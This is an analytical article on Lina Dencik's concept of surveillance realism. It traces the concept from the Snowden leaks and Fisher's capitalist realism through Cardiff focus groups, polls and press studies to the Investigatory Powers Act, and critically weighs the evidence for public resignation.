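# Surveillance realism: Lina Dencik's account of public resignation after the Snowden leaks

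## The Snowden leaks and the origin of the term

Surveillance realism is a condition in which people feel uneasy about the mass collection of their data but struggle to imagine a society without it, because the practice has come to seem ordinary and justified. Lina Dencik, who studies digital media and the politics of data, proposed the term in January 2015 while at Cardiff University. She was examining the British reaction, or lack of one, to the Snowden leaks. She is now a professor at Goldsmiths in London and directs the Data Justice Lab, which she co-founded, according to Goldsmiths' staff page *Lina Dencik*.

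### What the leaks showed

In June 2013 the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* began publishing secret documents they had received from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service. Many of the documents concerned its British counterpart, the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ). The first story, on 5 June, disclosed a court order under which the phone company Verizon handed over records of its customers' calls. The next day both papers described PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained the e-mails, chats, calls and videos of foreigners, and of an unknown number of Americans, from Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Apple and other companies. GCHQ's own programme, Tempora, intercepted internet traffic as it passed through cables. Several telecommunications companies, including BT and Vodafone Cable, took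 part in Tempora, and the NSA was a partner.

The documents also covered more familiar espionage, such as the tapping of Angela Merkel's phone. *The Advent of Surveillance Realism* (2017), an article Dencik later wrote with her Cardiff colleague Jonathan Cable, gives more importance to the agencies' monitoring of everyday communication by people who were not suspected of anything.

Much of what they gathered was metadata, which is data about a communication rather than its content. The Verizon order, for example, covered the numbers of both parties, location data, and the time and length of each call, but not the conversation. Such records can still reveal a lot. Ewen MacAskill, one of the *Guardian* reporters who met Snowden in Hong Kong, told a London seminar in January 2015 that he now encrypted much of his communication but still worried about protecting his sources (Garland, 2015, *Snowden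 and Beyond*). Encryption hides what a reporter and a source write to each other but does much less to hide that they were in touch.

People who agree on these facts still disagree about what to call them. British officials, and the parliamentary committee that oversees the agencies, speak of "bulk" data collection, meaning that an agency gathers data on whole populations instead of chosen suspects. Critics call this mass surveillance, a phrase that Sir David Omand, a former director of GCHQ, regards as a "category error". As Garland relays his argument, the agencies gather an enormous haystack of data that nobody reads, then use powerful tools as a magnet to draw out single needles, under legal and political oversight. Omand holds that surveillance starts when someone analyses a particular person's data, so by his definition the agencies have a limited number of people under surveillance.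 Critics hold that it starts at collection, because a state that has everyone's records can look into anyone's, and by their definition nearly everybody is under surveillance. *Surveillance Realism and the Politics of Imagination* (Dencik, 2018) lists this disagreement among the disputes that occupied policymakers after the leaks.

### The British response

On 26 October 2013 thousands of people marched in Washington against the NSA's programmes. Stop Watching Us, a coalition formed in June just after the first Snowden stories, organised the march. By the autumn it had more than 100 member groups, according to the American campaign site Privacy SOS. Germans protested too, under the slogan Freedom Not Fear. In *Stop Watching Us protests, but not in the UK*, a blog post written days after the Washington march, Dencik asked why so little had happened in Britain, even though GCHQ had played a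 leading part in the programmes.

There was some public opposition in Britain. On the first anniversary of the leaks, the Don't Spy On Us coalition held a day of action in London with speeches and panels, and a little over 500 people came. One of the panellists, writing in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Don't spy on us!* (2014), called the turnout "very inspiring", which suggests that British campaigners had modest expectations.

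Crowd sizes are a rough measure because a day of talks differs from a march on a capital. Germans had also just learned that a foreign agency had listened to their chancellor, and the British had no equivalent grievance. Dencik and Cable write only that the British response was "arguably" more muted.

If the public was quiet after the Snowden leaks, people may have been content, believing that the agencies were doing their job. They may have known next to nothing about the matter, or they may have disliked what they heard but seen no point in objecting. Dencik proposed that this last reason, which she called resignation, explained much of the quiet. People who are resigned to a practice go along with it because resistance seems futile, not because they agree with it. She had noticed resignation even among political activists, who might have been expected to be angry. Many were not greatly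 surprised that the state also stored their digital communications, since they already lived with CCTV on every street and knew that the police had infiltrated protest groups and that companies ran intelligence units against their critics.

### Fisher's capitalist realism

Dencik based the term "surveillance realism" on *Capitalist Realism*, a short 2009 book that the British cultural critic Mark Fisher wrote in the wake of the banking crisis. Fisher defined capitalist realism as the widespread sense that capitalism is the only viable political and economic system and that people can no longer "even imagine a coherent alternative to it".

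The second of the definition's two claims is much stronger, because someone may judge every rival to capitalism unworkable and still be able to describe one in detail. Fisher thought that even this ability was disappearing. His main example was *Children of Men*, a 2006 film about a world in which no child has been born for a generation. He argued that older dystopian stories used disaster as a pretext for imagining other ways to live. The world of *Children of Men* is only a worse version of the present, with internment camps next to franchise coffee bars. He summed up the idea with a saying, which people usually credit to Slavoj Žižek and the critic Fredric Jameson, that we can picture the world ending more easily than we can picture capitalism ending.

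The word "realism" can mislead here, since Fisher used it neither for the philosophical view that things exist independently of our minds nor for the foreign policy doctrine that states pursue power and security above all. He also meant something different by "capitalist realism" than the sociologist Michael Schudson, who had used the term earlier to describe American advertising. TheCollector's *Mark Fisher's Capitalist Realism vs. Neoliberalism* explains that Schudson saw this advertising as a counterpart to socialist realism, in that it showed the world as it ought to be under the reigning system.

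Fisher's sense of realism is closer to the everyday advice to "be realistic", meaning to expect less. During the miners' strike of 1984–85, the defenders of pit closures argued that keeping the pits open was not "economically realistic". Fisher called Margaret Thatcher's slogan that there is no alternative a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the miners' defeat helped to make it true. He compared the attitude to that of a depressive who treats every hope as a dangerous illusion. He also borrowed an argument from the French philosopher Alain Badiou to explain why this attitude persists. Defenders of an unequal order cannot plausibly call it ideal, so they say that everything else is horrible, and lowered expectations then seem acceptable in exchange for protection from terror and totalitarianism.

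That argument applies to surveillance almost without change. Dencik took over its general pattern, in which people see the faults of a system, suffer from them, and still cannot picture life without it. Fisher came close to the subject himself when he remarked in passing that the War on Terror had made crisis so normal that nobody could imagine repealing the emergency measures, but Dencik's first post on surveillance realism does not use that remark.

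### The LSE panel and the 2015 blog post

The occasion was a public debate titled "After Snowden", held at the London School of Economics (LSE) on 20 January 2015. Garland, then a doctoral researcher at the LSE, was in the audience and gives this date, as does the Munk School's *After Snowden*, a notice from the Toronto institute that co-sponsored the event. Dencik wrote that the debate happened "this week", so she wrote her post within a few days of it.

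Omand spoke for the agencies against Ronald Deibert, director of the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto; Gus Hosein, executive director of the campaign group Privacy International; and the Toronto historian Ronald Pruessen. The timing favoured Omand because gunmen had attacked the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris less than two weeks before. British politicians were also talking of reviving a bill on access to communications data that its opponents called the "snooper's charter".

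In *The Advent of Surveillance Realism*, Dencik was struck by how little anyone questioned surveillance itself. Hosein and Deibert did bring up privacy, warrants and accountability. But by her account, the discussion kept returning to how the state could carry out surveillance "safely", meaning without giving hostile governments and criminals access to the same tools and data. This concern is sensible, because anyone who finds an agency's hidden way into a messaging system can use it. But it is a concern about a side effect, and while people argue over the side effects of a practice, they aren't arguing over whether it should exist. Dencik did not blame the critics on the panel for this. In her view, they had to accept those terms to get a hearing at all, which meant they could ask for limits on surveillance but could not oppose the system.

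Dencik built a larger claim about accountability on this observation. In liberal democratic theory, officials exercise power under an elected government and have to justify to the public what they do with it. The question "what do you have to hide?" reverses this, because citizens have to justify wanting privacy and look suspicious if they refuse. Dencik thought the prominence of this question in the debate after the leaks showed "a disposition of defeat", in which people had agreed to make themselves constantly accountable to the state and no longer asked why they should. She held the British government largely responsible because it had presented surveillance as the unavoidable result of a dangerous world, in which any place out of the state's sight would serve only the "bad guys", a phrase Omand used repeatedly on the night.

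Dencik wrote that campaigners needed more than their existing tools for challenging surveillance and would have to widen people's sense of what other kinds of society are possible.

Garland's account of the panel partly supports Dencik's argument. She reports that Deibert wanted a "credible narrative" about the balance between security, rights and freedoms. Hosein accepted that surveillance needed a legal framework, and Pruessen thought that technology had moved too fast for anyone to know which conversations to have. Nobody in her account called for an end to bulk data collection. But Garland's own main question afterwards was why the authorities had kept the public in ignorance for so long, and she wondered whether they should have sought some measure of consent before they started. At least one listener, then, was still questioning the legitimacy of the surveillance as a whole.

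The critics' restraint may also have a simpler explanation, which is that Hosein and Deibert believed a democracy can legitimately carry out some surveillance under warrant and with proper oversight. Someone with that view has a fairly detailed alternative to bulk collection in mind. A single evening's debate is not enough to establish whether the two critics were restrained because they held this moderate view or because they could not imagine an alternative.

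The comparison with capitalism is also looser than the post suggests. Nobody in the lecture hall could remember Britain before capitalism, but most of the adults there could remember life before smartphones and social media, when far less of what they did left a digital record. If they could not imagine a society without ubiquitous surveillance, they could not imagine something they had lived through, which would be more surprising than Fisher's claim and would need more evidence. Dencik may have meant the weaker claim that people can remember such a society but cannot see a way back to it, but the post does not distinguish between the two.

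### From blog post to essay

When Dencik wrote the post, she was already working on "Digital Citizenship and Surveillance Society", a research project funded by the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), a British public body. The project ran from 1 October 2014 to 31 July 2016, according to its data record, *Digital citizenship and surveillance society* (Hintz, 2017). Arne Hintz of Cardiff held the grant, and the other investigators were Dencik, Karin Wahl-Jorgensen, Ian Brown and Michael Rogers. They divided the work into policy, technology, news media and civil society. The project's website, *The DCSS Project* (Cardiff University), lists the research on surveillance realism under civil society.

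The project's focus groups with members of the public began in February 2015 and its interviews with activists in March, so Dencik had the concept a few weeks before she had any of the data. She and Cable later gave their article the same main title as the blog post. Surveillance realism was therefore an interpretation they brought to the transcripts. This is not improper, since researchers usually start with a hunch, but readers of the study should ask whether the transcripts could have counted against it.

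By the end of that year the term had reached a wider audience. On 29 December 2015 Hintz and Dencik presented early findings in their talk *Media Coverage and the Public in the Surveillance Society* at the Chaos Communication Congress, a large annual meeting of hackers and digital rights activists in Germany. Dencik spoke of "a kind of surveillance realism" and distinguished public consent to surveillance from public resignation to it, which the blog post had not done.

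The distinction took time to settle. The post had described surveillance as something people "accept" as inevitable. In June 2016 the project team took a paper, *Living in Surveillance Society*, to a conference in Fukuoka, Japan. Its abstract still described the British public as having "internalized and accepted" the official justifications, as part of a trend towards surveillance realism. *Whistleblowers and journalists in the digital age* (Schapals, 2016) reported on the team's closing workshop, held in London on 27 June. In their 2017 article in the *International Journal of Communication*, Dencik and Cable wrote that the term does not indicate acceptance, let alone consent. A year later, in an essay for the philosophy journal *Krisis*, Dencik used it for "acceptance and resignation" together. By then she was applying it to datafication in general, the turning of social life into data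 that can be collected and analysed, including state surveillance.

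## What the focus groups and activist interviews found

In 2015 the Cardiff project held ten focus groups with members of the public and interviewed eleven political activists. Dencik and Cable based *The Advent of Surveillance Realism* on these conversations. They wanted to know how people in Britain understood digital surveillance about two years after the Snowden leaks, and whether people used to opposing the government reacted differently.

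### Who took part

The focus groups ran from February to August 2015, with three to eight people in each and 52 overall. Dencik and Cable chose participants for variety in ethnicity, income and region, and wrote that they were not statistically representative "in any sense". There were groups of students, retired people, South Asian people and African Caribbean people, four groups defined by income, and two groups of young Muslims, one of women and one of men. Half of the participants were in Cardiff or nearby Treorchy, although only about one Briton in twenty lives in Wales, and nobody was in Scotland or Northern Ireland. Nearly a quarter were young Muslims. Choosing people for variety is a sensible way to hear how different people talk about a subject, but it can't show how many people in the country hold each view.

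The researchers told participants only that the discussion would be about digital media, to avoid attracting people who already cared about surveillance. Each session lasted about 90 minutes and followed a guide of 24 questions on five themes: what surveillance meant to people, the Snowden leaks, the intelligence agencies, privacy and personal data, and online habits. After the first two themes, the moderator gave the group a summary of the leaks from the BBC's website. Many participants would have had little to discuss without it, but much of what they said about the agencies and privacy was therefore a reaction to news they had heard a few minutes earlier.

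The interviews took place between March and June 2015, and each lasted about an hour. The activists came from organisations such as Greenpeace, the Trades Union Congress, the Stop the War Coalition, the Campaign Against Arms Trade and the Muslim Council of Wales. Dencik and Cable found most of them through existing contacts. They left out digital rights campaigners and anyone who looked after an organisation's communications technology, because they wanted to know what activists in general thought.

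### What members of the public said

When the moderator asked about surveillance, people thought first of CCTV. Few brought up data collection themselves, and few knew the word "metadata". After the moderator steered them with examples, such as a phone's location records, they generally agreed that collecting such data was surveillance. Critics of the agencies share this view, while Sir David Omand rejects it.

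The focus group participants knew little about the leaks. In the Treorchy group, one person knew that Snowden was a whistle-blower but not much else. Another thought he had taken refuge in an embassy and then gone to Russia and Sweden, mixing up his story with that of Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks. A third thought he was in jail, where Chelsea Manning, the American soldier who had passed documents to WikiLeaks, was at the time. After hearing a summary of the leaks, many participants called Snowden brave and most thought the documents were in the public interest, but some asked whether he had first complained through the proper channels.

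Opinions about the surveillance were mixed, often within the same person. People accepted terrorism and crime as good reasons for it but also felt that it had gone too far or did not need to be so permanent. One student wondered whether being tracked was a problem at all if it never harmed anyone. The young Muslims had a more specific complaint. One woman said she would accept surveillance if the government used it properly, but she thought it was plainly aimed at Muslims. Participants from ethnic minorities, and those who knew somebody the state had watched, were generally more worried.

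Participants also kept switching between surveillance by the government, companies, employers and other people online. They found surveillance by companies easier to talk about because they could see its results in the advertisements on their screens. Dencik and Cable acknowledge that they could not cleanly separate attitudes to state surveillance from attitudes to the other kinds.

Hardly anyone used encryption or Tor, a browser that hides who is visiting a website. People said such tools were inconvenient or beyond their abilities, and some in the retired group associated them with suspicious activity. Instead, participants changed their privacy settings or were careful about what they typed. "I was scared to Google ISIS," said one of the Muslim women, who feared someone would think she was going to Syria.

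Researchers call this a chilling effect, meaning that people avoid lawful activities because somebody may be watching. Dencik and Cable cite several studies of it from the years after the leaks. Marthews and Tucker found a fall in Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms, and Penney found a fall in visits to Wikipedia articles related to terrorism. Hampton and colleagues described a "spiral of silence" on social media, in which people avoided debating surveillance, and the writers' association PEN American Center reported that American authors were censoring themselves. The search and Wikipedia studies are stronger evidence than focus groups because they recorded what people did, not what people remembered or said about themselves. One of the article's own examples is weak, because the woman in Bristol who watched her words on Twitter was worried about libel, which can be found in a tweet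 without an intelligence agency's help.

Dencik and Cable give most weight to a feeling that nothing can be done, which they report from all ten groups. "It's just going to happen. Get used to it, I guess," said one of the young Muslim men. A woman in the South Asian group thought it was too late to resist, since every phone call, card payment and journey on London transport already left a record. The third speaker they quote on this point, from the high-income London group, said that people in cities walk past cameras without noticing them. That sounds more like habit than powerlessness, because people who don't notice the cameras have no reason to feel defeated by them. Both quotations that express resignation come from minority groups, where worry about surveillance was also strongest. Resignation may have been less common among the other participants. The article has no counts to settle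 this, but Hintz records that the project deposited its transcripts with the UK Data Archive, so another researcher could check.

### What the activists said

The activists disapproved of mass surveillance more clearly than the public did, but the leaks had not surprised them, given the history of police infiltration. Most did not know the documents in depth, and some confused Snowden with Manning. The interviewee from the Campaign Against Arms Trade said Snowden had changed nothing about how the organisation worked. Another, from the People's Assembly Against Austerity, assumed the state would find out anything it wanted to.

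The activists took some precautions, such as discussing sensitive plans face to face, keeping certain subjects off the internet and holding some meetings without devices in the room. But several thought that surveillance was a problem only for groups more radical than theirs. The Stop the War interviewee said "we've got nothing to hide" and pointed out that the coalition broke no laws. The interviewee from the Muslim Council of Wales had less faith in this defence, and advised people not to do anything that others could misconstrue.

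Encryption was unpopular because many of these groups want to be open to newcomers, and secret channels seemed to contradict that. This objection had little to do with how difficult encryption is to use. The interviewee from ACORN, which organises local communities, had given up much of the encryption software because open organising worked better than small groups applying pressure. The TUC interviewee said the organisation would encrypt its messages if it saw a reason to, but had not seen one.

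The activists said they supported the people who campaign against surveillance, but they regarded the subject as one for specialists. Dencik and Cable call this outsourcing. The methods used to oppose surveillance may have encouraged it. In the companion article *Towards data justice* (2016), Dencik, Hintz and Cable write that resistance after the leaks consisted mainly of encryption and of lobbying over privacy and data protection. An anti-war or anti-fracking group with a few overworked organisers has little to contribute to either.

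### From the transcripts to the concept

Dencik and Cable define surveillance realism as a limit on both what people can do as citizens and what alternatives they can imagine. They take the unease and the feeling of powerlessness from the transcripts, and describe the result as "resignation, not consent". They had already made this claim with three other researchers in November 2015, three months after the last focus group. *Public Feeling on Privacy, Security and Surveillance* (Bakir, Cable and colleagues, 2015) concluded that state surveillance rested on public resignation "rather than apathy or consent".

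The "not consent" half of the claim is convincing if consent means informed consent, because people who had never heard of Tempora could not have knowingly agreed to it. But they could not have resigned themselves to it either. For the Treorchy group, ignorance explains two years of silence about the leaks at least as well as resignation does. Dencik and Cable could answer that people had resigned themselves to surveillance in general long before Snowden and so never looked into the details. This fits what the activists said, but it is a further claim, and a discussion held just after a briefing on the leaks is a poor way to establish it.

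Resignation also implies that people would object if they thought it would work. The young man who told himself to get used to it may well have been in that position. The ACORN and TUC interviewees were not, at least on encryption, which they could have used but chose not to for other reasons. Bakir and colleagues point to the growing number of people who block online advertising as indirect evidence that people would do more about state surveillance if they could. But in the industry survey they cite, 73% of those who blocked advertisements did so because they found them interruptive, and only 31% mentioned privacy.

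Dencik and Cable also include the unworried activists in surveillance realism, because they think someone who relies on having nothing to hide has adapted to the system. This makes the concept broad enough to cover people who fear surveillance, people who feel powerless against it and people who think it is somebody else's problem. The article does not make clear what an interviewee could have said that would count against the concept.

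### Whether the public accepted surveillance

Many Britons may simply have thought that security justified surveillance. Joel Rogers de Waal made a similar argument in *Security Trumps Privacy*, a YouGov article from June 2017. In a survey of 2,017 adults that February, 32% wanted the government to do more for security even if that meant less privacy, 24% thought the balance was about right, and 26% wanted more protection for privacy. On surveillance law, 47% agreed that it made everyone safer and was only a worry for people doing something illegal, while 31% thought that everyone should worry about it.

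Polls taken closer to the leaks are less one-sided. Cable (2015), in *UK Public Opinion Review*, gathered 38 polls from the first two years after the leaks, and Bakir and colleagues broke several down by age. The figures below are percentages, and the rows leave out people who chose neither side.

| Date | What the pollsters asked | For surveillance | Against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2013 | Whether police and security services should get phone and internet companies' records, without the content of messages | 47 | 43 |
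| August 2013 | Whether GCHQ was right to tap fibre-optic cables regardless of suspicion | 41 | 45 |
| October 2013 | Whether the security services should be allowed to store details of ordinary people's communications | 38 | 46 |
| February 2014 | Whether to reduce the threat from terrorists and serious criminals even at the expense of privacy | 71 | 29 |
| November 2014 | Whether people would let GCHQ monitor all their communications if it helped prevent terrorism | 51 | 41 |
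| January 2015 | Whether internet companies should keep data for 12 months and give the security services access | 53 | 31 |
| March 2015 | Whether the government should intercept, store and analyse all citizens' internet use and mobile communications | 36 | 44 |

The answers depended heavily on whether the survey mentioned terrorism. People narrowly opposed collecting ordinary people's data when the pollster described it by itself, but supported it when the pollster presented it as a way to stop terrorists. The January 2015 survey asked about Islamist terrorism first, and YouGov published it less than two weeks after the *Charlie Hebdo* attack.

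The table's figure of 47% for June 2013 combines 38% who called the proposal a good idea with 9% who thought it did not go far enough. Bakir and colleagues leave out the 9%, and so present this poll as showing opposition to bulk data collection. They do the same with a repeat of the question in July 2014, when 41% said the proposal went too far, 37% called it a good idea and 10% wanted it to go further. They also refer to "majorities" against surveillance when the figures are below 50%. The public was more evenly split than their report suggests. Views also differed by age, with only 24% of people aged 18 to 24 saying GCHQ was right to tap the cables, compared with 46% of those over 60. Consent may therefore describe the attitude of many older people much better than that of the young.

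A YouGov question from June 2014 bears most directly on the dispute because it separated disapproval from worry. According to Cable, 35% of people said that GCHQ's monitoring of online behaviour was wrong but did not worry them, and 32% said that it was wrong and did worry them. So about two-thirds disapproved, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people saw surveillance as a fair trade-off. But the larger group felt no worry, and surveillance realism is supposed to involve unease. Some of them may have stopped worrying because they saw no point in it, which would be a form of resignation, but others may just have had more pressing problems. Cable also lists a poll, published by the BBC in April 2014, in which 61% of British respondents considered themselves free from government surveillance, so they can hardly have been resigned to living under it.

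A later poll is stronger evidence against the idea that people accepted surveillance of everybody. ComRes (2016) asked 1,003 British adults when the government could acceptably access and monitor records of their e-mails, texts, calls and browsing. Thirty per cent said never, 38% said only if they were suspected of a crime, and 22% said only if they had committed one. At most one in ten would therefore have agreed without any such condition. Someone who shares Omand's view could still point out that the question was about looking at records, and that the 38% might accept bulk collection if the searches that followed were aimed at suspects. But 72% of respondents knew nothing about the Investigatory Powers Bill, which was then going through Parliament and set out the agencies' powers, so few can have had the distinction between collecting records and looking at them in mind.

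Dencik and Cable respond that the polls miss people's ambivalence. They argue that people contradict themselves about surveillance and do not know how it works, and that a fixed set of answers forces them to choose a side. There is good evidence for this. In August 2013 the police held David Miranda, the partner of the journalist Glenn Greenwald, at Heathrow under an anti-terrorism law, and YouGov ran two polls days apart on whether this was proper. Cable reports that in one, 37% approved and 44% disapproved. In the other, which mentioned ministers' claim that Miranda was carrying material that could damage national security, 46% approved and 36% disapproved. YouGov also concedes in its 2017 article that single closed questions are limited in what they can capture, and 38% of its respondents had no opinion on whether there was enough oversight.

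The psychologist Darren Ellis found similar ambivalence in interviews in South East England. His paper *Techno-securitisation of Everyday Life and Cultures of Surveillance-Apatheia* reports that many participants had hardly thought about surveillance before, so their views were still undeveloped and changeable. Some saw no point in worrying about something they could not avoid. But if people's views are this unsettled, they are weak evidence of either resignation or consent. A view that changes with the wording of a poll may also change with the summary a moderator reads out or with what the previous speaker said.

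The two methods still give different impressions ten years later. *UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing* (Powell, Oswald and Janjeva, 2025) used a citizens' panel and a survey of more than 3,000 adults and found strong overall support. In focus groups for Ipsos' *Public attitudes towards the development of the National Data Library* (2025), a study of government data sharing, people felt uninformed, thought they had little control, and widely assumed that the state already collected more data than it does. The studies cover different subjects, so they are not directly comparable, but the same person could well support an agency's work and feel powerless over it.

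Dencik and Cable's focus groups with 52 participants and interviews with 11 activists can show that resignation existed in Britain in 2015 and how people expressed it. They can't show how common it was or whether it outweighed approval. They also can't show that the leaks changed anyone's attitude, because the project has no interviews from before June 2013. Dencik began by asking why Britain was quieter than Germany or the United States, but the project can't explain this without German or American groups for comparison.

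### What nobody asked about alternatives

The claim that people struggle to imagine alternatives distinguishes surveillance realism from ordinary resignation, and it has the least support in the transcripts. Dencik and Cable list five themes for the focus groups and five for the interviews, and none concerns alternatives to surveillance. The closest is a theme about how activists had responded to the leaks. The researchers inferred this difficulty in imagining alternatives from what people said about being powerless, but people who feel unable to change something can still imagine an alternative.

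Some participants did mention modest alternatives. They wanted monitoring that was less permanent, or that did not single out Muslims. Members of the public could also describe a different system when researchers asked them to. SurPRISE, a European project on security technology, held day-long "citizen summits" in 2014 and invited participants to make recommendations at the end. Bakir and colleagues report that the British participants wanted an independent regulator, laws that people could understand, access to the information the security services held about them, and no private companies running the technology.

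Dencik and Cable might say that this supports their argument, because all of these proposals would regulate surveillance and none describes a society without it. Four-fifths of the same participants agreed that since the technologies existed, governments might as well use them. That could be resignation or a practical judgement, given that 90% of the participants also thought the technologies improved national security.

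## The 2018 essay: how alternatives become hard to imagine

In *Surveillance Realism and the Politics of Imagination*, published in *Krisis* in April 2018, Dencik used political theory to explain how a whole society could stop seeing its alternatives. She combined the Cardiff findings with other people's research and with theories of imagination, but did no new interviews, so the argument depends on whether each step follows from the last.

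### Imagination as something people share

Dencik draws on thinkers who treat imagination as collective, whereas earlier philosophers, from Aristotle to Kant, mostly treated it as an ability of individuals. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor uses the term "social imaginary" for the shared, mostly unspoken understanding of how society works and what is possible in it. People who queue at a polling station rely on such an understanding without needing a theory of democracy. Cornelius Castoriadis, a Greek-French philosopher, held that societies create these understandings, which then shape the people who live in those societies. But he thought people can always use their imagination to question what they have created.

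The French philosopher Paul Ricoeur distinguished two functions of this collective imagination. Ideology reproduces the image a society already has of itself, while utopia challenges the existing society by offering images of a different one. Dencik asks why ideology so often prevails. Part of her answer comes from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, whose term "hegemony" describes power that doesn't rely on force alone. A dominant group makes some concessions, and the media, universities and churches spread its outlook until it passes for common sense.

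Fisher did not write about social imaginaries, but Dencik thinks his "realism" adds to theories of them by drawing attention to how a system's defenders push alternatives aside and set the terms on which anyone may oppose it.

### How data collection became common sense

Dencik's main example of this process comes from shopping. Joseph Turow, an American communication scholar, and two colleagues described how retailers moved from sorting customers into broad demographic groups to tracking each one individually. Turow compares what shoppers learn from this to the "hidden curriculum" of schools, the rules pupils absorb through repetition rather than from lessons. A shopper who scans a loyalty card every week for a discount likewise learns that handing over data is part of buying things.

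Dencik believes that people learn the same lesson from much of digital life. She cites the sociologist David Lyon, who writes of a "surveillance culture" in which people take an active part. She also cites the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt, who thinks people share data less from choice than from "a feeling of necessity". She borrows José van Dijck's term "dataism" for the belief that data give an objective picture of human behaviour, and for trust in the institutions that collect them.

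Trust is hard to fit into an account of resignation, because people who trust the institutions holding their data have less reason to be uneasy. Dencik replies that attitudes are mixed and that people keep renegotiating them. That may well be true, but shopping is still a poor guide to state surveillance. Shoppers can see the discount and can usually leave the card at home, whereas nobody could opt out of Tempora and few had heard of it. Loyalty cards may explain why people got used to companies collecting their data, but Dencik turns to politicians and the press to explain why they put up with GCHQ doing so.

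### Press coverage of the leaks

The British state put open pressure on the *Guardian*. GCHQ officers watched as the newspaper's staff destroyed hard disks holding Snowden's files, and the head of MI5, the domestic security service, later accused the paper of giving terrorists an advantage. Politicians from all the main parties condemned the publication. Even a rival journalist, Chris Blackhurst of the *Independent*, wrote that he would not have published the documents, because he saw no reason to disbelieve MI5. But the *Guardian* kept publishing, and Dencik calls the destruction of the disks a "feeble attempt" to stop it.

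Her evidence on the wider press comes from *The Normalization of Surveillance and the Invisibility of Digital Citizenship*, in which her Cardiff colleagues Wahl-Jorgensen, Bennett and Taylor (2017) analysed 538 stories from eleven British newspapers and 249 from blogs, counting sites such as *The Huffington Post* as blogs. The stories covered five episodes: the first revelations, David Miranda's detention, the spying on embassies and world leaders, a parliamentary report on the murder of the soldier Lee Rigby, and the *Charlie Hebdo* attack. The table lists the ten most common opinions, as percentages of all opinions recorded in each medium.

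| Opinion | Newspapers | Blogs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surveillance is acceptable or necessary, or should increase | 9.0 | 7.9 |
| Surveillance is unacceptable or illegal, or should decrease | 7.5 | 19.6 |
| The leaks compromised the intelligence services' work | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| Internet companies should do more to fight terror | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Surveillance damages international relations | 5.4 | 4.4 |
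| Privacy must be balanced with national security | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| The intelligence services should be more transparent or accountable | 4.4 | 10.6 |
| Privacy is a human right that deserves protection | 4.4 | 7.8 |
| The leaks are in the public interest | 2.7 | 7.7 |
| The intelligence services should not access personal data | 0.4 | 5.8 |

Newspaper readers saw a fairly even argument about surveillance. Support for it was the most common opinion, with 109 instances against 91 for the opposite view. But opinions critical of surveillance or favourable to the leaks came to about 25% in total, against about 21% for the other side. That lead disappears without the complaints about international relations, which were more about Angela Merkel's phone than about ordinary people's records.

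Dencik overstates the findings when she cites this study for the claim that most newspapers thought the leaks had compromised the intelligence services. That opinion made up 6.1% of the total, though it appeared more than twice as often as the opinion that the leaks were in the public interest.

Better evidence for normalization comes from whom the newspapers quoted and whom they described as targets. Politicians and their spokespeople made up 40.8% of sources, and citizens only 5.9%. When newspapers identified a target of surveillance, it was the public in 22.5% of cases, compared with 43.5% in the blogs. The choice of episodes partly explains these figures, since one was about spying on leaders and two followed terrorist attacks. *Surveillance normalization and critique* (Wahl-Jorgensen, Bennett and Cable, 2017), a companion study of the same newspaper stories, found that the public accounted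 for 56.7% of the targets in coverage of the first revelations. In a test on 23 blog stories, agreement between coders fell below the usual 80% threshold for several variables, including sources, so small differences in these figures deserve little weight.

The companion study included interviews with eleven journalists who had covered surveillance. Most were critical of it, and some complained that their profession had repeated official claims without checking them. The researchers attribute the gap between the journalists' views and the coverage to the routines of news reporting, in which journalists keep their own opinions out of a story and rely heavily on official sources. If the main parties agree about surveillance, the coverage will lean towards their position even when the reporter does not share it. The project's discussion paper, *Surveillance discourse in UK broadcasting since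 the Snowden revelations*, likewise found that justifications for surveillance often came from government figures, who usually referred to terrorism.

This account of how surveillance came to look normal in the news is plausible, but it involves less deliberate planning than Dencik's phrase "active normalization" suggests. Counting the opinions in newspapers also can't show what readers concluded from them. The focus group participants had learned so little about the leaks that this coverage is unlikely to have had a strong effect on them.

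### Campaigners and the Investigatory Powers Act

After the leaks, the government consulted digital rights groups on surveillance law, which was unusual. Dencik regards their role as mostly "token". They won some specific points, but only by giving up on a fundamental review of mass data collection. She sees this as the kind of concession Gramsci described, which stabilizes a system by giving its opponents a small stake in it.

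Some of the campaigners saw it differently. *Towards data justice*, the 2016 article by Dencik, Hintz and Cable, quotes one who said that groups like theirs used to try to kill a new law and would probably fail, but could now show the Home Office how to improve it and "have a proper conversation". This campaigner remembered outright opposition as an option, having tried it, but thought that negotiation achieved more.

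The result was the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which set out the agencies' powers to intercept communications, hack into devices, and hold large sets of personal data. Dencik considers it the leading example of a country extending surveillance after Snowden. She compares it to the 2008 bank bail-outs. Fisher had written that the bail-outs, far from ending capitalism, were a "massive re-assertion" of the idea that there is no alternative to it, and Dencik says the Act did the same for surveillance.

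In both cases a shock that might have weakened powerful institutions left them stronger. But the banks had failed and needed rescuing, while the agencies' programmes had only become public. The Act extended powers, but it also created Judicial Commissioners, who must approve the most intrusive warrants, including those for bulk interception. Previously a minister could sign such a warrant without a judge's approval. Dencik could reasonably call this another concession, but a check on ministers has some value even if it leaves bulk collection in place.

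### The case against encryption, lobbying and lawsuits

Dencik accepts that resistance after the leaks made mass data collection more contested, but argues that it did little to change the social imaginary. Encryption leaves people to protect themselves as far as their skill and patience allow. Lobbying and litigation require legal and technical knowledge, which keeps the debate among experts. She compares this to green consumerism, which the writer Naomi Klein criticised for turning a problem of corporate power into a matter of personal conscience.

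Dencik also objects that many campaigners presented "targeted" surveillance as a harmless alternative to mass surveillance. She cites Seda Gürses, Arun Kundnani and Joris van Hoboken, who point out that states have long used targeted surveillance to control particular communities and suppress dissent. This is a good objection, because a campaign for targeted surveillance offers little to people the state already finds suspicious. It also fits the complaint of the young Muslims in the Cardiff focus groups, who thought the government was already targeting them.

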